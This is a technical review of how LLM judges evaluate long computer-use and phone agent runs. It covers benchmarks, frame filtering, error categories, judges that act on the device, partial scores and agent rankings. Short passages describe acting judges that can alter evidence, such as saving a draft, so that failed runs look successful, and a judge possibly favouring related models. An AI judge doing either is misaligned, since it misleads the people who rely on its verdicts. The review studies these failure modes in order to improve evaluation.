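*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) has 200 long web tasks, each with 3 to 12 written criteria, such as "report the lowest forecast temperature in Syracuse over the next seven days". The judge assesses each criterion separately, receiving every screenshot and action from the run each time. The run succeeds if it meets all the criteria.

*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same judge for 184 tasks on a simulated personal computer and adds a rule that a criterion fails if a later step undoes it. Under that rule, the flight search in which the number of adults goes back to one would fail, whereas A3's essential-state judge would pass it. Since each call covers the whole run, the judge can also compare hotel prices that are 50 frames apart. It could still miss the unrequested changelog, because its instructions are to ignore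 everything except the criterion in question.

To validate the judge, people labelled each criterion in 120 Odysseys runs by Claude Opus 4.6.

| Judge | Kappa | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion at a time, scored per criterion | 0.79 | 92.3% | 93.9% | 96.0% |
| One criterion at a time, scored per run | 0.85 | 92.6% | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| WebJudge, scored per run | 0.51 | 75.2% | 84.2% | 69.6% |

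The per-run rates imply that the judge rejected about 2 of 65 successful runs and accepted about 7 of 55 failed ones. If its misses were independent, 96% recall on each of six criteria would give only 78% recall on whole runs. The actual figure was 97%, so the misses must have fallen mostly in runs that had failed anyway. Requiring every item on a list therefore doesn't necessarily make a judge reject many good runs.

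The comparison with WebJudge is not entirely fair, because the human labels follow the same criteria as the new judge, while WebJudge generates its own key points. The published rates also imply that the share of successful runs differed slightly between the two judges' evaluations, so the labels or runs were not exactly the same. All 120 runs come from one agent, and the results are not broken down by run length. MyPCBench relies on this validation, although its tasks are different.

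The number of frame readings is simply

frame readings = frames × criteria

A MyPCBench run has up to 100 screenshots and an average of 6.5 criteria, so judging a full-length run requires 650 screenshot readings on average, in six or seven calls. With 13 criteria, the most any task has, it requires 1,300. An essential-state judge with three-frame windows and a step of one would need 294 readings, but 98 calls.

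If a judge rereads the run for each criterion, multiplying the average run length by the number of criteria gives a fair estimate of the step readings needed for a whole benchmark. Opus 4.6 averaged 81.3 steps on Odysseys, which has 1,225 criteria, which gives about 99,600 readings. On MyPCBench, it averaged 46.5 steps with 1,191 criteria, which gives about 55,400. Reading each run only once would take about 16,300 step readings on Odysseys and 8,600 on MyPCBench.

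Jang and colleagues keep this affordable by using a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In AgentHorizon, the same model scored only 75% on the simple runs when it judged a whole task at once. The runs and labels differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that a weak model can judge long runs much better when it has one thing to check. Running the Odysseys judge on AgentHorizon's pairs would test this.

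The number of readings will grow with the agents' step limits. When Jang and colleagues raised the limit on Odysseys from 100 steps to 200, Opus 4.6's success rate rose from 44.5% to 76.5%. A benchmark that stops agents early to limit the number of readings would miss many of those successes.

### Discarding the parts of the screen that repeat

Consecutive desktop screenshots are mostly identical. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this redundancy to keep the screenshots larger. They turn a run into a video with one frame per step and train a model, ExeVRM, to judge the run from the instruction and the video, without the agent's actions or reasoning.

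A vision encoder first describes each small patch of a frame with a list of numbers. Two filters then remove patches before the language model receives them:

1. **Within a frame**, the program links neighbouring patches whose descriptions are nearly the same. If a linked group has more than 40 patches, it drops the whole group. This removes blank backgrounds.
2. **Between frames**, the program compares each patch with the last one it kept at the same position. If the similarity is above 0.9999, it drops the new patch. Otherwise it keeps the patch and uses it for later comparisons.

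A patch stays only if it passes both filters. If the number of adults in a form goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1, the second filter should keep the patch with the digit after each change and drop the rest of the form. Because it compares each patch with the last one kept rather than with the previous frame, it can also detect a gradual change. The first filter is riskier because it could drop a faint but important mark along with the plain background around it.

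The ablations, tests that change or remove one part of the system, support this concern.

| Model | Frames and filters | Accuracy | Recall | Memory at 50 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 360p, full frames | 79.3% | 77.8% | – |
| 4B | 720p, within-frame filter | 77.6% | 72.6% | 56 GiB |
| 4B | 720p, between-frame filter | 80.3% | 79.3% | 68 GiB |
| 4B | 720p, both filters | 80.1% | 82.5% | 49.5 GiB |
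| 8B | 360p, full frames | 81.5% | 80.5% | – |
| 8B | 720p, both filters | 84.7% | 87.7% | – |

(4B and 8B are model sizes, in billions of parameters. 360p and 720p are frame heights in pixels.)

Dropping repeated patches preserved accuracy better than dropping blank areas, which mainly saved memory. The larger frames improved the 8B model's accuracy by about 3 points. With 789 test runs, differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance. Unfiltered 720p frames did not fit in memory, so the table has no result for them and can't show how much the filtering itself reduces accuracy.

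ExeVRM 8B had the highest overall accuracy in its designers' test, ahead of GPT-5.2, which scored 75.0%. But most of the test resembles ExeVRM's training data, in that it pairs successful recordings with mismatched instructions that GPT-5.2 wrote. On the quarter of the test that used real agent runs, ExeVRM and GPT-5.2 tied at 82.5%, and two other commercial models scored higher.

It is also not yet a solution for very long runs. The test gives each model at most 100 frames and samples evenly from longer runs. Song and colleagues found ExeVRM less reliable on very long runs in which the agent tries several things before succeeding, because it can mistake the early attempts for failure.

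### What each way of handling length gives up

The table compares four approaches on a run of 200 desktop screenshots, each 1920 × 1080 pixels. The token counts cover only the images and follow the Claude rule. The last row assumes the judge opens 12 frames, as GPT-5.5 did on average.

| Approach | Frame readings | Image tokens | What the judge can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, for comparison | 200 | 538,000 | nothing on the screens |
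| Shrink to 512 × 332 | 200 | 46,000 | small text and marks |
| Sample 48 frames | 48 | 129,000 | states that appear only briefly |
| Windows of 5, step 3 | 330 | 888,000 | links between distant frames |
| Fetch 12 frames | 12 | 32,000 if read once | anything it doesn't look for |

**Shrinking** the screenshots keeps every step with the least computation, and the direct judges in AgentHorizon show that it can work well. How much it harms judging depends on the task. A judge can still recognise a pentagon in a small image, but perhaps not a wrong digit in a spreadsheet. On phone runs, accuracy held up until the screenshots became very small.

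Sampling 48 frames evenly from a run of 200 takes about one frame in four, so a confirmation message that appears in a single frame has a 24% chance of being included. The chance rises to 72% if the message stays for three frames, and a message that stays for five is certain to be included. Sampling did almost no harm on phone runs because most of them had fewer than 48 frames. On long web runs, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* found that judges with a fixed subset of frames did systematically worse, which is why its verifier selects frames for each criterion.

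**Windows** keep every frame at its original size, but they use the most tokens here. Merging each window into one image, as A3 does, would use fewer tokens but shrink the screens. The 66 calls also give the judge 66 chances to credit a state that never occurred. No published test seems to cover A3's windows on runs of this length. In the web test by Nam and colleagues, windows of eight screenshots did worse than shrunken screenshots even on runs of 35 to 50 steps.

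**Fetching** lets the judge enlarge the frame that matters, but only if the judge picks it out as worth checking. In *OpenComputer* (2026), the judge reads the action log, picks the steps likely to show evidence for each criterion, and can retrieve more screenshots if those are not enough. It matched human verdicts on 95 of 120 desktop tasks, while checkers written in code matched on 113. Some of the decisive evidence, such as earlier output in a terminal window, was not visible on the screen, so keeping every frame at full size would not have revealed it.

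A judge with access to the computer can look for that evidence directly. The judge in *WeaveBench* (2026) opens the files the agent produced as well as the record of its steps. VeriCUA, by Sun and colleagues, also tested a version that can read files and databases after the run ends. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, this version accepted 14% of failed runs, compared with 28% for a judge that assessed the supplied observations in a single call. It abstained on 22% of the cases, and it needs access to the machine in the state the agent left it.

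## Where judges go wrong, case by case

Researchers often describe a judge's mistakes as hallucinations, but a false statement such as "the agent saved the note" can have three quite different causes:

- **The judge didn't receive the evidence.** A screen in the run settles the question, but the judge's input leaves it out.
- **The judge misread the evidence.** It received the decisive screen but overlooked it, misread it or drew the wrong conclusion from it.
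- **No screen contains the evidence.** Nothing that appeared during the run settles the question.

The choice between final-state, sequence-state and essential-state evaluation mainly affects what the judge receives. If the judge misreads that material, the fix is a better model or a better question. If no screen shows the evidence, the judge has to look for it outside the recorded run.

### Phone runs that nearly every method misjudged

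Wang and colleagues took the MobileJudgeBench runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong and sorted those runs into seven categories. The five methods were the two A3 methods and the judges from SPA-Bench, AndroidArena and AgentRewardBench. There were 48 such runs with GPT-5-mini as the backbone and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

| Category | Example | GPT-5-mini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
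| **Successful runs rejected** | | **30** | **7** |
| Last-frame anchoring | The agent created a folder, then moved to another location | 12 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar success state | The agent opened a new conversation, but the judges expected a sent message | 9 | 4 |
| Invisible state change | The agent added songs to the queue but never opened the queue | 7 | 1 |
| Verification gap | The agent edited a profile, but no screen confirms that the account became private | 2 | 1 |
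| **Failed runs accepted** | | **18** | **71** |
| Constraint violation | The agent opened a parking lot, and no judge checked that it was the nearest | 5 | 27 |
| Partial completion | The agent wrote a note but didn't save it | 5 | 27 |
| Surface UI match | The agent reached a list of flights but never identified the cheapest | 8 | 17 |

The same five methods judged the same runs, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the backbone. GPT-5-mini tends to reject a run without clear proof of success, while Qwen tends to accept one that looks right. The two lists share 22 runs, 17 of them false positives. These 17 include all but one of the failed runs on the GPT-5-mini list, and a vote between the two models would not have caught them.

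Two people independently sorted a sample of 30 cases and agreed on 29, so the categories are easy to apply consistently. Some categories still overlap. For example, the definition of a constraint violation includes "cheapest" as an example, but the cheapest-flight case is filed under surface UI match.

These counts describe the hardest runs, not judging errors in general. With GPT-5-mini, the essential-state judge made about 204 errors on the full dataset, and at most 48 of them are on this list. The list leaves out any error that two or more methods avoided, so it should underrepresent cases where one judge didn't receive the right screen.

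### What the A3 methods could fix

In last-frame anchoring, missing evidence explains the final-state judge's errors. The other four methods all receive some record of the whole run, as screenshots, text or a summary of the steps. If at least four of the five methods were wrong, at least three of the four that had this record still rejected the run, probably because they overlooked or discounted the evidence.

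Sequence-state and essential-state evaluation should both help with the folder task, because both are designed to include the moment when the folder appears. Wang and colleagues don't report how the essential-state judge did on these 12 runs, and they didn't test sequence-state evaluation at all.

The published rates show that giving the simple baseline more frames mostly corrected wrong rejections. With GPT-5-mini, going from the last frame to as many as 48 recovered about 64 successful runs, while false positives barely changed, from 63 to 62. With the three other backbones tested, the extra frames recovered between 28 and 41 successful runs, and the change in false positives ranged from about 21 fewer to 7 more.

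More frames would not help when a judge doesn't know what the benchmark counts as success. In the example, the instruction is "Start chatting in message", and the benchmark counts the task as done once the new-conversation screen is open and ready for a recipient. The judges read the screen correctly but failed the run because no message had been sent. This is a disagreement about what the task requires, so it falls outside the three causes. A human-written list of essential states could settle it if the writer knows the benchmark's rule. A model-written list might include "a message has been sent", which would make the wrong verdict almost certain. Nobody appears to have tested either kind of list on this problem.

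In the song queue and private profile tasks, some of the evidence a judge needs never appears on screen. The agent added each song through a menu that then closed, and it never displayed the queue. A sequence-state judge could infer success from the series of menus, but an essential-state judge looking for "the songs are in the queue" would find no matching screen, and neither would a final-state judge. In the profile task, brief pop-up messages confirm two of the three changes. Sequence-state and essential-state judges could both find those messages, but the essential-state judge would still mark the run as failed because the third change is unconfirmed. These predictions are based only on how the judges are designed.

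**Essential states look like the natural remedy for wrongly accepted runs.** Listing "the selected parking lot is the nearest", "the note has been saved" and "the agent has named the cheapest flight" makes the judge check each overlooked requirement separately. A sequence-state judge sees the same screens but answers only the broad question of whether the task is complete. A final-state judge may not even see the list of parking lots it needs to compare.

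The measurements don't support this for Qwen, the backbone with most of these errors. Its essential-state judge accepted 22% of failed runs, and its final-state judge accepted 20%. The model may match a listed requirement to a screen that only looks right, or the list may leave the requirement out. The published results don't show which happened, because Wang and colleagues don't give the lists for these runs.

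In the case of the unsaved note, the text editor showed an unsaved draft on the screen, so an attentive judge had reason to suspect that the file didn't exist. But the judge could confirm this only by checking the phone's file system.

### What one desktop judge got wrong

*CUARewardBench* analyzes the errors of only one judge, GLM-4.5V-106B with the strict prompt. The analysis covers 53 errors, nearly all of the roughly 54 that the judge's published error rates imply. The judge received the complete sequence of screenshots, so missing screens can't explain its mistakes.

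| Type of error | Errors | Example | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 19 (35.8%) | The agent set the decimal separator to a comma. The judge confirmed this, then argued itself out of it | failure |
| Visual misreading | 16 (30.2%) | The agent struck through a line except for the last few characters, and the judge missed the gap | success |
| Misread action | 9 (17.0%) | The agent clicked "OK" in a dialog box, but the judge believed it hadn't confirmed | failure |
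| Missing software knowledge | 8 (15.1%) | Asked to enlarge the text, the agent magnified the whole screen. The judge didn't know that Ubuntu has separate settings for these | success |
| Evidence on no screen | 1 (1.9%) | The agent compressed an image to under 600 KB, but no screen gave the file size | failure |

About four-fifths of these errors were failures of reasoning, vision or software knowledge. The judge had the relevant screens but drew the wrong conclusion, so giving it more of the run would not have helped.

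Essential-state evaluation could prevent the reasoning error in the table, because the model can't withdraw a state it has already reported. But it also can't withdraw a state it reported by mistake, so the net effect is uncertain, and no experiment has isolated it.

A final-state judge has an advantage with visual misreading because it sees the struck-through line at its largest, provided the line is still on the last screen. The line is smallest in a merged image of the whole run. The experiments with smaller screenshots support this in general, although they didn't test small formatting errors like this one.

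The judge misread actions partly because its input didn't include a list of them. Under this prompt, it had to work out each click by comparing consecutive screenshots. None of the A3 methods receives a list of actions either, but sequence-state evaluation and overlapping windows include the screens before and after a click, while final-state evaluation doesn't. The Tencent team recommends marking each click's position on the screenshots and reports that this greatly reduces such errors, but gives no figure.

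If a judge doesn't know how the software works, showing it different frames won't fix that. A person who knows Ubuntu could tell the judge what to look for by writing "the text size setting has changed" as an essential state, but this is also untested.

Only 1 of these 53 errors arose because the needed evidence appeared on no screen, compared with 9 of the 48 on the GPT-5-mini list (the invisible changes and verification gaps). The two lists cover different tasks, but they were also selected differently. The GPT-5-mini list contains runs that nearly every method misjudges, so it will tend to include more cases that cannot be settled from the screens. Such cases may be rare among all errors and still limit how accurate a judge of recorded runs can become.

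### Judges that go and look

The songs in the queue would be easy to check by opening the queue. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PRORE*, describe a judge, ProRe, that does this with a second agent:

1. From the instruction, a reasoning model writes a short checking task. If the user asked for two photos, the task might be to find the newly taken photos in the gallery.
2. After the first agent stops, the second agent carries out the checking task on the same device.
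3. The second agent summarises both the original run and its own findings as short claims.
4. The reasoning model discards irrelevant claims, compares the rest and gives a verdict.

In one test, an agent moved a note called "shy_king_copy.md" to another folder. A file with a similar name was still in the old folder, and a judge working only from the screenshots mistook it for the note and marked the run as a failure. ProRe's second agent found the note in the new folder in 5 steps, compared with the 11 steps the first agent took to move it.

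VAGEN, the judge that Cui and colleagues built, starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the actions. If these don't settle whether the agent completed the task, it opens earlier screenshots. If those don't settle it either, it investigates the computer itself with typed commands, short Python programs or the mouse and keyboard. On phones it has no command line, so it operates the apps.

The third main source of evidence is *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which the same models judged 516 runs, both with and without tools. The runs cover web research, files and databases, and office software.

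All three teams published comparisons of a judge with and without the ability to act:

| Judge | Runs | Measure | Can't act | Can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRe | AndroidWorld | accuracy | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| VAGEN | OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as agent | accuracy | 78.5% | 83.1% |
| VAGEN | OSWorld-Verified, UI-TARS-1.5-7B as agent | accuracy | 79.2% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | AJ-Bench | F1 | 59.0% | 72.4% |
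| DeepSeek V3.2 | AJ-Bench | F1 | 64.5% | 77.3% |

(The VAGEN rows use the benchmark's scripts as the standard, and these wrongly reject some successful runs. Against human labels, the full version was right on 92.9% and 93.4%.)

The gains are consistent, though some rest on few runs. ProRe's percentages fit one run for each of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks, so its 4.3-point gain amounts to five runs. Its false positives fell from nine to four, while its false negatives stayed at four. Checking alone helped little. A basic version used a simple fixed question instead of planned checking tasks, and gave the reasoning model raw observations instead of claims. It was right on 89.5% of runs, with about three false positives and nine false negatives. Planned checking tasks raised accuracy to 91.4%. Adding claims raised it to 93.1%, because false negatives fell from about eight to four, even though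 false positives rose from two to four.

Most of VAGEN's benefit came from operating the graphical interface. VAGEN judged 79.4% of the Claude runs correctly without the mouse and keyboard, and 82.0% without the command line and Python.

Some of VAGEN's 8-point lead over the best judge that can't act may come from its access to earlier screens. That judge scored 84.7% against human labels on the Claude runs, but it received only the last 15 screenshots of runs that could last 50 steps. ProRe, which can also act, scored 87.3% in the same test. On AndroidWorld, the two judges that can act scored 93.1% and 91.4%, a difference of two runs.

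In AJ-Bench, GPT-5-mini gained most from tools on office tasks, where its F1 rose by 18 to 31 points. With tools, it rejected 29% of the successful presentation runs, down from two-thirds. But the three office sets contain only 24 to 42 runs each. The benchmark also supplies these runs as lists of actions, so part of the gain may come simply from letting the judge see the finished document.

### What looking costs, and where it fails

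Dai and colleagues report that ProRe costs 6.3 cents per run, four to six times as much as the judges they compared it with. Cui and colleagues found that VAGEN averaged 17.4 steps and viewed 11.9 images on the Claude runs, compared with 6.4 steps and 5.4 images when it couldn't act. The agent it was judging averaged 28.5 steps, so checking a task took about 60% as many steps as attempting it. The device also has to stay in its final state until the judge finishes.

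A judge that takes actions to check a run can fail at its own task. ProRe's second agent completed only 66.7% of the AndroidWorld checking tasks, although these were easier than the original tasks. Results also depended heavily on the reasoning model. With GPT-5 in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro, ProRe's accuracy was 86.2%, lower than the 88.8% it reached with Gemini and no checking.

Judges sometimes check the wrong place. Cui and colleagues note that ProRe's reasoning model writes the checking task without access to the run or the device, so the task can involve finding things that don't exist. One of ProRe's published examples seems to have this problem. The original task was to copy expenses from a text file in the note-taking app Markor to a separate expenses app, but the checking task is to find the logged expenses "in the pro expense file in Markor".

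A judge can find the evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. In a task from AJ-Bench, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content to a new folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge compared the files, found seven duplicate pairs and noticed the stricter reading of the instruction, but passed the run because it considered the agent's reading defensible. Shi and colleagues found that DeepSeek had misread what its tools returned in about 60–67% of its errors on the office tasks. When judges can use tools, they sometimes misread evidence they would otherwise have lacked. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, tools lowered F1 on file tasks from 69.8% to 62.7%.

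No one seems to have tried an acting judge on the hardest MobileJudgeBench runs. It should help with the song queue, the private profile and the unsaved note, because the answer is still on the phone after the run. It should help less with the cheapest flight, because prices can change between the run and the check.

### Changing the evidence while checking it

An acting judge can create the missing file while checking the unsaved note. If it taps "Save", or if the app saves the draft when the judge leaves the editor, the failed run looks like a success. Dai and colleagues evidently foresaw this, because they instruct the second agent never to report its own actions as the first agent's work, and the reasoning model to discard claims about accidental saves and unintended edits. These instructions protect the verdict only if a model notices the accident, and they don't restore the original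 state.

The prompt used to generate ProRe's checking tasks adds to the risk, because two of the several example goals it provides as a style to follow would change something. One makes the calendar week start on Monday, and the other marks a book as read.

VAGEN has an optional read-only mode, which relies on an instruction in the prompt and a second model that reviews the judge's actions, not on restricted permissions. Cui and colleagues used this mode to check the same device several times and take a majority vote. Accuracy was only slightly lower without the restriction, so they infer that the judge rarely alters important evidence. They don't report how often this happens, and they recommend running the judge in an isolated environment with limited permissions.

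Shi and colleagues avoid touching the original machine by replaying the agent's actions on a separate one for each run. They had to drop office tasks that didn't end in the same state every time. Replaying is also unsuitable for many of the live apps in A3, where repeating a purchase could place a second order. A judge for those apps would have to work on the original device. VAGEN checks the recorded screens first, which at least limits how often it needs to interact with the device.

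## Partial scores, agent rankings and training rewards

Agent rankings and training rewards could both be based on a partial score, such as A3's essential state achieved rate (ESAR), instead of a pass/fail verdict. A partial score is most useful when every agent fails a task.

### When every agent fails

A3 has 30 hard tasks, which take a person more than ten steps. All six agents failed all 30, according to both the hand-written checkers and the LLM judge. That result hides real differences, because even an agent that succeeds on 5% of such tasks would fail 30 in a row about a fifth of the time. ESAR does separate the agents, as these results from Chai and colleagues show:

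| Agent | Success, medium tasks | Success, hard tasks | ESAR, medium tasks | ESAR, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 15.6% | 0% | 40.1% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.8% | 0% | 27.2% | 29.4% |
| InternVL2-8B | 5.2% | 0% | 20.3% | 20.5% |
| AppAgent | 5.2% | 0% | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.6% | 0% | 16.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

The gap between UI-TARS and GPT-4o on the hard tasks is too large to be due to chance, but with only 30 tasks, chance could explain the gaps of a few points in the middle of the table.

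Three agents in the table have a higher ESAR on hard tasks than on medium ones, although their success rates fall to zero. The increases are small, but a measure of ability should have dropped. Hard tasks probably contain more easy states. In one of them, the agent has to search Booking.com for a stay in Beijing on given dates, sort the results by price and report the lowest. It can get credit for several states by opening the app and filling in the form, before it reaches anything difficult. Long runs also give the judge more chances to credit a state that never occurred.

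### What goes into the fraction

ESAR counts every state equally. The Gmail task in A3 has two states, so an agent that only opens Gmail scores 50%. Opening Booking.com takes about the same amount of work but scores 14% on the flight task, which has seven states. An agent's average therefore depends on how many short tasks the benchmark contains.

The partial score also depends on who wrote the lists. In the AutoEval test, about a tenth of GPT-4o's sub-states were redundant and another tenth were optional. Sun and colleagues argue that redundant states do little harm because an evaluator can treat them as a single state. That is true of the success verdict, but redundant states change the fraction unless someone merges them. Suppose the flight list contained both "Booking.com is open" and "the Booking.com home page is showing". An agent that only opened the app would then score 2/8 (25%)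 instead of 1/7 (14%). An optional state lowers the score of an agent that takes a route without it.

ESARs are therefore comparable only when the agents attempted the same tasks and the judge used the same lists. Published figures also need checking. In A3, GPT-4o scored 15.1% on the operation tasks, which are 143 of the 201, and more than 7% on the rest. A plain average over tasks would be about 13%, but its overall ESAR is given as 9.1%.

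Partial scores for phone agents predate A3. *AndroidLab* (2024) reports a sub-goal success rate for its operation tasks, each sub-goal being tied to specific information on a page. It checks the sub-goals in sequence, so its score isn't equivalent to ESAR, which ignores order.

### A pass mark below 100%

A3 counts a run as successful only if the fraction is 1, meaning the run reached every essential state. Wang and colleagues tested whether a lower pass mark would work better on their 931 phone runs. They first measured how well the fraction separates successes from failures across all pass marks, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The fraction's AUROC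 was between 0.82 and 0.88, depending on the backbone.

With GPT-5-mini, requiring 80% of the states was more accurate than requiring all of them:

| Pass mark | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 78.1% | 92.3% | 63.8% | 6% |
| 80% of states | 81.2% | 85.6% | 77.4% | 15% |

(The last column is calculated from the others.) The lower mark accepted about 67 more successful runs and about 38 more failed ones. It can help only on lists of five or more states, because a run that misses one of four states scores only 75%, which is below the mark.

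At these error rates, the lower mark is more accurate only when more than about 39% of runs succeed. In a set like A3's, where perhaps 10% succeed, it would cut accuracy from 91% to about 85%. The gain is also modest, and at 81.2% the essential-state judge is still less accurate than the simple baseline with only the last frame (83.8%).

The number of judging methods that vote "success" is a better score than the fraction of states. With all six methods voting on the same backbone, the AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96. The best number of votes to require depends on the backbone. Requiring five votes gave 95.3% precision and 65.2% recall with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 87.1% precision and 87.8% recall with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose judges tend to be lenient.

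Voting adds little for the number of tokens it uses. Running all six methods on GPT-5-mini takes about 59,000 tokens per run, roughly 17 times as many as the simple baseline alone. Accepting a run on three votes gives an F1 of 91.6%, the same as the baseline.

Having the judge rate its own confidence would take less compute, but it didn't work. The baseline's prompt requires a rating of high, medium or low, and the models gave "high" for at least 95% of verdicts and never gave "low".

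### Checking progress against human labels

An AUROC based on success labels can't show whether a failed run with six of seven states really got further than one with three. Checking this requires people to label progress within each run. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes more than 67,000 such labels for 305 desktop tasks with 2,814 sub-goals.

A model split each task into sub-goals, and people corrected the lists. They kept only tasks whose sub-goals depend on one another in order. Annotators then went through an agent's run and answered four questions about every step:

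1. Which sub-goal is the agent working on?
2. Is that sub-goal feasible in this environment?
3. Did the step make observable progress towards it?
4. Did the step complete it?

If the sub-goal is to add a slide at the end of a presentation, clicking "New Slide" counts as progress, and as completion only if the required slide now exists. Checking finished work usually counts as neither. A reviewer labelled each run independently before seeing the annotator's labels, and sent the work back if the two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of steps. A task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours.

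The judges received the same runs, with the agent's reasoning and actions as well as the screenshots. The first four rows below give macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers. Each question counts only where the judge got the previous one right.

| | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-goal targeted | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
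| Progress | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Completed | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Sub-goals with the right final status | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| Average error in a run's partial score | 4.0 points | 7.0 points | 10.4 points |
| Cost of judging all 305 runs | – | $250 | $15 |

(Both models used their maximum reasoning effort. Luna is the smaller and cheaper of the two.)

Judges can tell whether a sub-goal was completed almost as well as another person can. A judge that always answered "completed" would have been right for only about 65% of the sub-goals. Judges are much worse at telling whether a step made progress or whether a sub-goal was possible. People marked 15.3% of the sub-goals targeted at each step as infeasible, and Sol marked 5.1%.

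The second-to-last row is the best available evidence on how far to trust a score like ESAR. Sol's partial score for a run was off by 7 points on average, so a gap of a few points between two runs means little. Averaging over many tasks reduces the error if the scores are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. These results don't validate A3's own judge, which receives much less of the run at once.

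The partial score and the success rate can also rank agents differently. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of the feasible sub-goals and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 86.7%, but Opus finished every feasible sub-goal in 77.7% of tasks and Sol in 74.8%. Sol's failures may have come later in the tasks than Opus's. When sub-goals depend on one another, an agent that fails early also loses all the later ones, so a late failure lowers the partial score less.

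Another possible explanation is that the judge favoured related models. GPT-5.6 Sol was both the judge and one of the agents, and the three GPT-5.6 agents have the three highest sub-goal scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider favouritism unlikely because Sol ranked four other models above itself on success rate, but they don't make the same check for sub-goal scores.

### Short segments or the whole run

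The OSWorld-Pro judge went through three main designs. The first used a separate call for each pair of step and sub-goal, so a run of 55 steps with nine sub-goals needed 495 calls just to establish which sub-goal each step targeted. These calls also didn't account for the order of the sub-goals. The second design handled one step per call and gave the judge the sub-goals that earlier steps had targeted. It needed far fewer calls, but they had to run one after another, and the judge mostly reused information from previous calls.

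The final version sends the whole run in one request and asks for all the labels at once. It uses about 145,000 input tokens per run. Requests could reach 500 megabytes, and only the GPT-5.6 models accepted them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues chose this design because it avoids repeated calls and waiting. One request can work well, but they give no accuracy figures for the versions they abandoned, so it is unclear whether it is more accurate than several.

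*AndroidLens* (2025), a benchmark of long phone tasks, uses GPT-4o to judge each run in segments of about ten actions. For each segment, GPT-4o decides whether the agent has reached the current milestone. If it has, GPT-4o moves on to the next milestone, and the new segment starts just after the step that completed the previous one. If not, GPT-4o looks for the same milestone in the next segment. It checks a group of milestones together when their order doesn't matter. *AndroidLens* argues that GPT-4o makes fewer mistakes this way than when it judges a very long run in one pass.

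Both teams could be right about their own models, since GPT-5.6 is far newer than GPT-4o. But when milestones are checked in order, a single mistake by the judge can greatly lower the partial score. If the judge overlooks the first milestone, it keeps looking for that one and never credits the later ones, so a nearly perfect run can score zero. In A3, the same mistake would lose the run credit for only one state.

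### Ranking agents with an imperfect judge

A leaderboard can put agents in the right order even if the judge misstates their success rates. To test this, Wang, Gu and colleagues treated each of their four models on each of six benchmarks as a separate agent, 24 in all. They compared each of 30 judges' rankings of these agents with the ranking from human labels, using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

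Across the 30 judges, the correlation between a judge's F1 score and how faithfully it ranked agents was 0.90. The correlation was 0.89 for accuracy, 0.87 for balanced accuracy and 0.00 for precision.

A short calculation explains most of this. Let *h* be an agent's true success rate, *r* the judge's recall and *f* the share of failed runs it accepts. The success rate the judge reports is

reported rate = *r* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*) = *f* + (*r* − *f*) × *h*

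If *r* and *f* are the same for every agent, the order stays correct whenever *r* is greater than *f*, but the gaps between agents are multiplied by *r* − *f*, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. With A3's final-state judge on GPT-5-mini, this factor is about 0.55, so a true gap of 20 points becomes about 11. In practice the error rates vary from agent to agent, and each of the 24 agents had only 19 to 67 runs. A few misjudged runs can reverse a reported gap more easily when it is small.

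Precision doesn't determine that factor. A judge can have high precision because it rarely marks runs as successful, but its low recall then shrinks the differences between agents' scores.

| Judge and backbone | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Rank correlation | Average error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline, GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 0.96 | 5.4 points |
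| AgentRewardBench, Qwen | 79.9% | 95.3% | 84.2% | 0.96 | 10.4 points |
| A3 essential state, GPT-5-mini | 92.3% | 63.8% | 78.9% | 0.90 | 15.9 points |
| A3 final state, GPT-5-mini | 90.5% | 61.9% | 77.3% | 0.77 | 14.2 points |
| AndroidArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.1% | 66.9% | 79.8% | 0.69 | 14.8 points |

The AgentRewardBench judge with Qwen inflates success rates by accepting many failed runs, but it ranks the agents far better than the three more precise judges below it.

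Judging essential states instead of the final state made little difference to agent rankings. Averaged over the five backbones, the rank correlation was 0.88 for A3's essential-state judge and 0.87 for its final-state judge. The simple baseline did better, at 0.95. Both A3 judges misestimated success rates by an average of 9.7 points.

These correlations probably make every judge look better than it is, because the 24 agents' true success rates range from 14% to 89%, while agents on a real leaderboard are often only a few points apart. The study also measured the judges' quality and their rankings on the same 931 runs.

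### Rewarding agents during training

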